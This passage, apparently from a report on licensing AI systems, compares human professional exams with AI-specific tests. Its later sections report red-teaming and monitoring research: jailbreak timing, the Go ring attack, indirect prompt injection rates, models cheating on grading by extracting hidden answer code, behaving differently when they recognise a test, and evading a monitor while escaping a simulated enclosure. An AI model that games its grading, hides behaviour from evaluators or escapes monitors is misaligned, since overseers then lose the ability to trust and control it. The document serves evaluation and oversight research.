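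The argument from lives lost is weakest when the car is exactly as safe as a human driver, because replacing drivers then saves nobody right away. It also depends on being able to tell a car that is 10% safer from one that is 10% more dangerous. Another RAND report, which Shariff and colleagues also cite, estimated that proving such a difference would take billions of miles of driving, far more than test cars can cover. A regulator may therefore have to approve a car before being sure that it is safer than a human driver.

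### One rule for hiring, and an audit for software

A long-standing rule in American hiring applies equally to selections made by people and by machines. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally see evidence of discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. If a recruiter or a program advances 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which is below 0.8. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination complaints, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and failing it doesn't by itself prove that an employer broke the law.

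New York City then added a requirement that applies only to software. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, bans employers from using an automated tool to hire or promote people unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit reports the same kind of ratio, by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). An employer whose software scores 0.6 can comply with the law by publishing that figure, although it may still face a claim under discrimination law.

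Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't show whether a company has broken the law. In an earlier study of 13 audit reports, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8.

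Good ratios may mean little when many applicants haven't stated their sex or race. Suppose the records show that 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advanced, a ratio of 0.84. If another 40 applicants, all women, left the question blank and 5 of them advanced, the true ratio is 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule.

They also criticise measures that don't match how employers use the tools. For software that scores applicants, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If half of 100 men and half of 100 women score above it, the ratio of women's rate to men's is 1, meaning the rates are equal. But if the employer interviews only the top ten, and eight of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave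 auditors to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

New York City has poorly enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the city's agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

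The equal-risk argument gives no reason to exempt human recruiters from such an audit. People still discriminate in hiring, and an employer can calculate selection rates for its recruiters the same way it does for its software. If only software must be audited, employers also have a reason to say that a person made the decision. Hill's worry about new and hidden forms of discrimination could justify extra checks on software, but those checks would have to detect something that selection rates don't show. An auditor could, for example, submit the same CV in two file formats and see whether the score changes.

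## Whether an exam written for people measures the same thing in a machine

A licensing authority infers a candidate's competence from their exam answers. Whether the same inference is valid for a language model depends partly on the exam's design.

### How designers calibrate a test

Sühr and colleagues, who want AI-specific tests to replace human ones, use a personality questionnaire to explain how tests for people are designed. The designers decide which traits they want to measure and in whom, for example English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. They write questions that each trait should influence, give them to a sample of those adults and look at which answers go together. If people who call themselves inventive also tend to call themselves curious, the two questions may reflect one trait. The designers drop questions that don't fit, write new ones and repeat the trial. Exam bodies often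 try out new questions on candidates in a similar way, and discard any that weak candidates do better on than strong ones.

A simple model of a single answer is

Xᵢ = aᵢ + lᵢT + eᵢ

Xᵢ is the score on question i, and T is the underlying trait, such as skill at diagnosis. The intercept aᵢ is the expected score for someone whose T is zero. The loading lᵢ is how much the expected score rises when T rises by one, and eᵢ is noise, such as a lucky guess. Calibrating the test means estimating the intercepts and loadings from a sample of people.

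An exam has measurement invariance across people and language models if people and models of equal ability have the same distribution of scores. Formally, F(X | T = t, g) = F(X | T = t) for every trait level t and every group g, where F is the distribution of scores X. A weaker version, metric invariance, requires only that the loadings, which measure how strongly each item is related to the trait, be the same in every group.

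The same exam score can reflect different levels of skill in a person and a machine. Suppose that skill at diagnosis, T, runs from 0 to 10 and that, ignoring noise, people score 40 + 5T on an exam. Language models score 70 + 2T, because they can pick up many marks from the way the options are worded. If a doctor and a model both score 80, the doctor's skill is 8 and the model's is 5. A model with no diagnostic skill would score 70, the same as a doctor with a skill of 6.

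The two totals don't reveal the difference, so researchers use confirmatory factor analysis, which estimates the intercepts and loadings separately for each group and tests whether they differ. A simpler check is to compare which questions each group gets wrong most often. The mismatch that García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón found on the Spanish exams is evidence against invariance.

Both checks can miss a difference in what the exam measures. If something other than ability makes every question easier for models, by exactly as much as greater ability would, their answers look the same as those of abler candidates. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the exam, such as performance at work.

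### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues see two mismatches when a model takes a human test. First, the designers calibrated the test on people, so the intercepts and loadings, which relate answers to the trait being measured, may be wrong for models. Similarly, the SAT, the American college admission test, would not suit young children because its designers built it for older teenagers. Second, the construct, meaning the trait as the designers defined it, may not apply to models. Psychologists identified personality traits by studying how people differ from one another. Models may differ in other ways, and a trait like anxiety may mean nothing in them.

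A humanlike score is poor evidence that a model has a humanlike trait. Personality questionnaires often contain opposite statements, and the scorer reverses the answer to one of them. If a model answers 4 out of 5 to both "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet", the second answer is reversed to 2, and the average is 3, which is close to what most people get. Some models do tend to repeat one answer like this.

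In an appendix, Sühr and colleagues compare people and GPT-4 on one statement, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness. They gave GPT-4 the whole questionnaire 100 times and took the human figures from an earlier sample of 470 people. The statement's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in people and 0.25 in GPT-4. Squaring these loadings shows that open-mindedness accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. In GPT-4, the statement was tied almost as closely to neuroticism as to open-mindedness.

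This is weak evidence about professional exams, partly because it concerns a personality test and a 2023 version of GPT-4. The study also treats one model as a population, which Sühr and colleagues accept is disputable. Unlike a hundred people, who have different personalities, a hundred runs of one model may differ only by chance. A trait that stays the same in every run can't explain variation between runs, so the loading could be low even if GPT-4 had a perfectly stable personality. A more convincing check would compare people's answers to a medical or legal exam with those of many different models.

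Such a check runs into the problems that they say researchers must solve before building good AI-specific tests. It isn't clear whether a model should count as an individual or a population, or what a representative sample of models would be, since many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard were built from the same few. Models also change so quickly that a calibration may soon be out of date, and leaked questions inflate their scores. Researchers must also work out which traits are worth measuring in a model. But they have an advantage over psychologists because they can rerun the same model with the answer options reordered or control what it learned in training.

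Sühr and colleagues grant that benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to compare models, are good for ranking. When researchers rebuilt two image-recognition benchmarks with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. However, such rankings are reliably stable only among models trained on the same data, so a model that outperforms people on one task may do worse than them on a similar one. A ranking also isn't enough to decide whether to license a model, because the best of ten models may still be unsafe.

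### Human methods without human exams

*AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, a position paper by Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), argues for borrowing the methods of human testing rather than the exams themselves. The main one is adaptive testing, which is used in the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions. In an adaptive test, a computer re-estimates the test-taker's ability after each answer and chooses the question that will reveal the most about it.

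The computer needs to know how each question behaves. In the model that Zhuang and colleagues describe, the probability of a right answer is

P = c + (1 − c) · σ[α(θ − β)]

where θ is the test-taker's ability, β is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. The function σ rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. If c is 0.2 and a test-taker's ability equals the difficulty, P is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

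A common measure of how much a question reveals is α²P(1 − P), where P is the test-taker's chance of answering correctly and α is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. If α is 1, a question with a 50% chance of a correct answer scores 0.25 and one with a 95% chance scores 0.0475, so a tester learns about five times as much from the harder question. In one study that Zhuang and colleagues cite, 50 well-chosen questions from a benchmark of nearly 1,000 gave a ranking that correlated at 0.9 with the ranking from the full set. On the correlation measure used, 0.9 means that about 95% of pairs of systems were in the same order in both rankings.

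The two position papers agree that an exam written for people may not measure the same thing in a machine, which is the point that matters most for licensing. Zhuang and colleagues would estimate α, β and c from the answers of AI models, because questions that are hard for people can be easy for models and the reverse. Their example is whether 9.12 or 9.9 is larger, a question that confused some earlier models. They also allow that the field may need a new discipline of "Machine Psychometrics", which is close to what Sühr and colleagues ask for.

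Zhuang and colleagues disagree with Sühr and colleagues about which traits to measure. Zhuang and colleagues suggest adapting human attitude scales. In one of their examples, an AI rates how much pride it takes in improving. Sühr and colleagues would first want evidence that the answer reflects anything like pride. Zhuang and colleagues also think that models are similar enough in design and training to share one scale, while Sühr and colleagues leave that open.

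A scale calibrated only on models doesn't show how they compare with doctors. An ability of 1.6 on it means 1.6 standard deviations above the average model in the sample. To place a competent doctor on the same scale, testers would need questions that a doctor and a model of equal ability are equally likely to answer correctly. A regulator that wants to express a human-equivalent standard as a test score therefore needs at least some questions with this property, called invariance.

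### Potemkin understanding

A short exam can test a large subject because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables. All of that person's haikus will be wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. The paper uses the term "keystone" for a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept.

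A model that misunderstands a concept in a way no person does could still answer every keystone question about it correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. They conclude that a human exam is a valid test of a model only if the model's misunderstandings resemble people's. An exam could happen to catch some misunderstandings that people don't have, but examiners choose questions and write the wrong options with human mistakes in mind.

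To see how often models can define a concept but fail to use it, researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time both when writing examples and when editing them. When judging whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27% of the time, while guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then said, when asked, that the word didn't rhyme.

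In a second experiment, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. The failure rate was 0.62 on the same scale, which means a model's grade conflicted with the expected one about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because a model can mark its own wrong answers as correct.

The study's main weakness is that it doesn't measure how people perform for comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but plenty of students can recite a definition and then fail to apply it. A definition may therefore be a poor keystone, the paper's term for a set of questions that people answer correctly only if they understand the concept. The researchers tested this by simulating stricter keystones that also required several correct judgments about examples,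 and the models that passed did only modestly better on later questions. However, they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly, and a test-taker who slips on one question in twenty would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the concepts came from medicine or law, so the failure rates can't be applied to a current model taking a medical exam. The argument about what human exams assume doesn't depend on those rates.

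### Altered exam questions

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of them. A candidate who works out the diagnosis should be able to see that it isn't listed. All six models did worse on the changed questions, by between 8.8 and 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two trained to reason at length before answering, lost the least.

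Bedi and colleagues take the drops in score as a sign that models rely on familiar patterns, but they didn't test people on the altered questions. People also find such questions harder. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) cites research in which students' average score dropped from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer. That drop is larger than either reasoning model's, although the students took a different test.

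Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 21 newer models in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 88% to 53% on the final exam for medical graduates. MediPhi, a small medical model, nearly doubled its score without any gain in medical knowledge, because the change rewarded its tendency to choose "none of the answers is correct".

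*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on difficult published cases with four options. When the right answer was missing, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time. When the only safe choice was "I don't know", it chose that about 25% of the time, no more often than random guessing would.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), the newest study, removes the answer options. In the usual multiple-choice format, the best models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 94.7% on American licensing questions, above the 87% recorded for human experts. Across three sets of medical questions, the average score of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they had to write their own answers.

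| Test-takers | Change to the questions | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, in earlier research | "None of the above" is right | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | "None of the other answers" is right | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | "None of the other answers" is right | 80.9% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Polish exam | "None of the answers is correct" is right | 88.3% | 52.8% |
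| MediPhi, Polish exam | "None of the answers is correct" is right | 33.5% | 61.0% |
| Twelve models, on average | No options | 82.3% | 50.9% |

Some of the last drop in scores is due to the test rather than the models. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from every question in the three sets, including questions like "Which of the following is true?", which nobody can answer without them. Lasik and colleagues removed the options only from questions that seemed able to stand alone, and their best model averaged 63% on those. They also told the models to give only the answer, which may have hurt models that do better when they reason first.

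Memorisation doesn't seem to explain most of the high scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. No model could reconstruct more than 26.8% of the questions, and each model correctly answered more than half of all the questions despite being unable to reconstruct them. A model may still have seen a question that it couldn't reconstruct.

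Models can also reach the right option for bad reasons, and they get the same mark as if their reasoning were sound. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) had four fairly small models explain their choices on Spanish residency exams. Between 13% and 38% of their correct answers involved rejecting another option for a wrong reason, and the models were about as confident in those answers as in the soundly reasoned ones.

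These results show that models' scores depend heavily on the format of the questions. To test for invariance, people and models would both have to sit both versions of the exam, to show whether the format affects models' scores more than people's. If doctors lost 20 points on the altered version and a model lost 35, the extra 15 would be evidence that the original exam overstates the model's ability. The altered questions would have to be mixed with ordinary ones. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2024) left people out of its own test because they would soon have noticed that "None of the above" was always right.

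### Predicting performance at work

A regulator could reply that it doesn't need to know what an exam measures, as long as the systems that pass do the job well. In principle, this is right. In the invented example, a doctor who scores 80 has a skill of 8, and a model with the same skill scores 70 + 2 × 8 = 86. The regulator could keep 80 as the pass mark for doctors and set 86 for models. It could find the mark for models by comparing their exam scores with their results at work, without measuring T or assuming invariance.

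Without such data, an exam score supports only a narrower prediction. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on other questions of the same kind. That score alone does not establish whether the model will do well with patients.

The regulator would need exam scores and work results for a good number of systems. The work results should come from the real job, for example from consecutive patients whom the system advised, followed long enough to show which diagnoses were wrong. Assessors should judge doctors' cases the same way, without knowing whether a case was handled by a doctor or a system. The systems also have to be used as they would be after approval, with the same software and the same staff checking the output.

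Finding enough systems to test whether exam scores predict work results may be difficult. Suppose the two correlate at 0.6 across ten independent systems. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the true relationship could be anywhere from absent to strong. With 50 independent systems, the interval narrows to between 0.39 and 0.75, but 50 products built on the same three or four models wouldn't be independent.

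To predict which system will do better at work, an exam must also produce scores that differ between systems. In the tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, the six larger models scored within six points of one another on the American licensing questions, and the top four were statistically indistinguishable. Adding weaker models would widen the range, but a relationship between exam scores and performance at work that holds between weak and strong models may not hold among the strong ones.

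If exam scores predict how well this year's systems do with patients, they may not do so for next year's. Once developers know the pass mark, they can train a model on exam-style questions until it passes, whether or not it gets any better with patients. The regulator would have to keep checking its predictions against newer systems, and change the pass mark when the predictions are wrong.

A regulator could instead measure each system's work directly, without relying on an exam. If a system makes a serious error in about 2% of consultations, estimating that rate to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence takes roughly 3,000 consultations (1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 3,012). A regulator with those data has little use for the exam result, except as a cheap way to screen out weak systems before a trial puts patients at risk.

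Even a trial of 3,000 consultations can miss a rare failure. If the system always mishandles a combination of symptoms and drugs that comes up once in 10,000 consultations, there is a 74% chance that the trial won't include a single case. A tester who suspected the problem could write a dozen such cases and find it in an afternoon.

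## Failures that human exams do not look for

A tester has to decide which problems to suspect before writing test cases for them. People who write exams for human candidates suspect the mistakes that humans make, but AI systems also make other mistakes. A failure counts as AI-specific if a person who passed the same exam would very rarely fail in the same way.

The comparison is between AI systems and people who passed the exam, because the exam has already excluded everyone else. Suppose only one qualified doctor in 10,000 is prone to a certain mistake. A question that exposed it would take up every candidate's time and fail almost nobody who would otherwise pass, so a sensible examiner leaves it out. If one in five of the AI systems on sale is prone to the same mistake, a regulator who uses the same questions will miss all of those systems.

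### Faults that people share

Language models sometimes cite court cases or medical papers that don't exist. Lawyers get citations wrong too, usually by misremembering a name or a year. A lawyer who makes up a whole case, with judges and quotations, nearly always knows it, but a model can do so without intending to, because it writes citations as it writes everything else, by producing words that are likely to follow the ones before. People who have passed a bar exam almost never invent cases unknowingly, so the difference in rate is enough to meet the criterion. Multiple-choice exams don't require citations, but a tester can have the system write a few hundred pieces of advice and look up every source.

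Flattery doesn't meet the criterion, because human advisers also tell clients what they want to hear, especially when the client can take the business elsewhere. Models learn to do the same when their training rewards the answers that users like best. Flattery is easier to detect in a model, though. A tester can ask the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion added, and the model won't remember the first time, whereas a human adviser would.

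Overconfidence is also common in people, including the Americans whom Shariff and colleagues asked about their driving. It can be harder for a client to notice in an AI system. A doctor who doesn't know the answer may hesitate or offer to ask a colleague, while a model can state a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Testers can measure overconfidence by asking the model for a probability with each answer. If it assigns a 90% probability to each of 100 answers and only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

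### Inputs crafted to cause errors

A neural network learns from examples and usually does well on inputs that resemble them. But the possible inputs far outnumber any set of examples, and an attacker can use a computer to search for ones the network gets wrong. Nobody can search for a doctor's mistakes this way, because a doctor would not answer a million variations of one request.

With chatbots, attackers mostly look for ways around the safety rules. Testers give skilled people access to the system and measure how long they take to find one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has done this with several companies' models. According to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its testers took to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between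 model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers still found some way to bypass every system they tested. Several hours is also little protection, since whoever finds such a method can share it.

The best-documented case comes from the board game Go, where programs overtook the strongest human players in the 2010s. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, a leading Go program. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. It steered KataGo into building a ring of stones, which it then captured because KataGo failed to recognise the danger. The same strategy worked on other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to win with it without computer help.

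KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The developer's retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But after the researchers trained that attacker further against the new program, using only 8% as much computing power as the defence had used, it won 92% of games.

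Their second defence was to train an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, but it lost often to new ones. For the third, they replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses with another, and the ring strategy beat that program too. A program that looks at more positions before each move is harder to beat, as some of their results show:

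| Program under attack | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, extra training positions | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, extra training positions | Sacrificed stones, no ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, extra training positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
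| Defender after nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Ring, from a new attacker | 512 | 81% |

Tseng and colleagues think the most likely cause is that these programs learn by playing against themselves. An opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. If researchers could play a human champion a million times without the champion learning, they might find weaknesses too, but amateurs easily learn to see the danger to a ring of stones. The jump from 0% to 92% is more useful to a regulator, because the retrained program would have passed a test that replayed the 2022 attack but failed one that trained a new attacker.

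### Instructions hidden in documents

An AI agent that handles email or reviews contracts receives its user's instructions and the documents as one stream of text. It has to learn which parts are instructions and which are only material to read, and an attacker can write a document that makes it confuse the two. People fall for fraudulent emails too, but a lawyer who finds a line in the other side's contract telling her to forward her client's files doesn't forward them.

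*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models with indirect prompt injections. They made 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

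A 0.5% rate would be excellent for an ordinary error, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 200 would succeed about 63% of the time (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰), and sending 200 emails costs almost nothing. Real attempts aren't independent, since one that worked can work again. A regulator should ask how much effort a success takes, as AISI did with safety rules.

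### Rewording and easy tasks

A model can give different answers to two questions that mean the same thing to a reader, because it responds to the exact text. Wording also affects how people answer surveys, but a doctor who recommends surgery when the notes begin with the patient's age won't usually advise against it when the age comes last.

To test whether wording changes a model's answers, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks most questions in six wordings. A tester also needs to repeat questions in the same words, because a model's answers vary anyway. In an earlier study that Kaplan cites, answers from the same version of a model disagreed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. If a model changes its answer on 7% of exact repeats and 12% of rewordings, only the extra 5 percentage points are due to the wording.

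The format of the reply can matter as much. Kaplan also cites a study of nine models that a researcher had trained further on insecure computer code. Afterwards, 0.68% of their answers were misaligned, meaning they went against the behaviour the models' developers intended. The rate doubled when the researcher asked for answers in a structured data format, the kind a company uses to connect a model to its other software. A safety test that asked only for ordinary prose would therefore have measured half that higher rate.

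Human exams rarely check whether a strong candidate can do easy things, because people who can do the hard parts of a job can almost always do the easy parts. KataGo is a counterexample. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes another, Claude Mythos 5. The model can plan a sophisticated cyberattack, but it often attacked in simulated situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

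A regulator can test for such gaps with tasks that no qualified person would fail, and require a nearly perfect score. This takes many tasks, since ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence requires about 3,000 successes in a row.

### Gaming the grading

Developers often train models on tasks that a program marks, such as writing code that must pass a set of checks. The training reinforces whatever raises the mark, which can include exploiting a fault in the marking program. A model may then do the same in a test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the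 expected answer.

METR tried to estimate how long a task the model could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), reports that METR's estimates ranged from 11.3 to 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating.

Exam invigilators watch for human candidates cheating with notes and phones. They don't check for tampering with the marking software, because no candidate in an exam hall can get into it between questions. To test whether an AI model will cheat in this way, an examiner can deliberately leave a flaw in the grading, forbid the model to use it, and count how often the model uses it anyway. A model that games its grading might also cheat in real work. If a hospital asked it to shorten a waiting list, for example, it might record patients as seen when nobody had seen them.

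### Changes after an update

A developer can update a model without changing its name, and the company that uses it can train it further for its own purposes. Either step alters the numbers in the network that produce all its behaviour, so a change meant for one task can affect others. Kaplan cites research in which models trained to write insecure code also gave hostile answers to unrelated questions. Human practitioners also change, through illness or age, but taking an accounting course doesn't change a doctor's attitude to her patients.

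The basic test is to ask the same questions before and after the update. In another study that Kaplan cites, researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name was the same, but the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Small changes are hard to tell from chance. In one of Kaplan's examples, the rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 independent answers from each version, a difference of that size could easily be chance. A tester would need about 2,000 from each to be reasonably sure that the rate had changed.

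Kaplan also found that the effects of harmful training can go unnoticed when a model reasons before it answers. He trained two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them reasons step by step, and even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, it behaved no differently from a copy trained only on correct advice. Its behaviour changed only when the share reached 90%. But when Kaplan switched off its reasoning, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a model could pass a test with reasoning on and then misbehave in a cheaper setting. Kaplan induced these changes deliberately in small models, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary updates have such effects.

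### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that a system will behave at work as it does in the test. That assumption is less secure if the model can recognize that it is, or may be, under test, which is called evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was being evaluated.

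Models are also fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave twelve models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, and asked them to judge which were which. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the strongest about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. At each of the three companies with several models in the study, the newest model did best.

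A model that recognises a test might behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it believes nothing in a simulation has consequences. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, although the original incident involved real people. A model could also hide an ability by answering badly on purpose.

A test can underestimate how often a model acts improperly if the model behaves better when it believes it is being tested, and adding questions makes the result more precise without correcting this error. Suppose a model acts improperly in 0.1% of tasks when it believes it is being tested and in 2% otherwise. If it believes this in 90% of test tasks and 10% of real ones, the test will show a rate of 0.29%, while the real rate is 1.81%.

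The evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), published by OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, such as meeting a warning or a restriction midway through a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose moved them substantially in the other.

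A model may perform differently in a test than it would at work, and this affects both human exams and AI-specific tests. It may do better in a professional exam because the exam's purpose is obvious. AI-specific tests often conceal their purpose, and a model that guesses wrong may do worse than it would at work. Pure tests of knowledge are less affected, because recognising an exam doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks.

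Developers acknowledge the problem but don't always say how large it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A blog post by cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), complains that the company's documentation for Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. AISI found that two other Anthropic models never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but it couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

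Human candidates also behave better when watched. A learner driver, for example, checks the mirrors more often with an examiner in the car. Licensing authorities can tolerate this because they don't rely on the exam alone. A trainee doctor would find it hard to keep up a pretence through years of supervised work, but a new model hasn't been through a comparable period of supervision.

Testers can make tests look more like real work, for example by taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. But the rest of the conversation may contain text by another model. Li and colleagues found that the original model still affected whether a conversation looked real even after they had replaced the last nine messages.

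### Failures that nobody has listed

A list of known failures leaves out the ones nobody has found yet. Go programs had been superhuman for years before anyone published the ring attack, and a regulator who tested them in 2021 would have had no reason to look for it. New models may also fail in ways that older ones didn't, and developers can train a model to pass tests for the listed failures without removing their cause.

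One answer is open-ended red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail by any means they can think of. Red teaming uncovered the Go attack, and He and Zharmagambetov plan to update their results every quarter with new competitions because fixed tests become outdated. But when testers find no failures, the result is hard to interpret, because the system may be sound or they may have run out of time. A regulator can interpret the result better if it knows how many people searched, for how long and with what access.

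Another answer is to monitor the system after approval. A monitor, often a second AI model, reads an agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning, and stops the agent or alerts a person when something looks wrong. Nobody has to specify in advance which failure to look for. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

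凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which AISI asked models to break out of a simulated enclosure while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected enclosure, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

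Reading a model's written reasoning helps less when the model can solve problems without writing its reasoning down. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Models that AISI had tested earlier could only manage problems that would take a student up to about 6 minutes.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In Kaplan's experiment, readings of this activity changed steadily as the share of harmful advice rose, even while the reasoning model's answers stayed the same. Such readings can also help with evaluation awareness. According to cheema, Anthropic's investigators found signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. In another study that Kaplan cites, researchers trained a model to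 behave differently when tested, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users.

Researchers using these methods also have to guess which trait to look for, such as deception, before they can find its traces in the network. The methods require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually don't have. A regulator that wanted to rely on them would have to make access a condition of approval.

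## One system in many copies

Every licensing exam passes some people who should have failed. The public can tolerate this partly because each unfit doctor sees a limited number of patients, and the next doctor probably has different weaknesses. If an exam wrongly passes an AI model that advises millions of people, all of them face the same weaknesses.

### The same average with a wider spread

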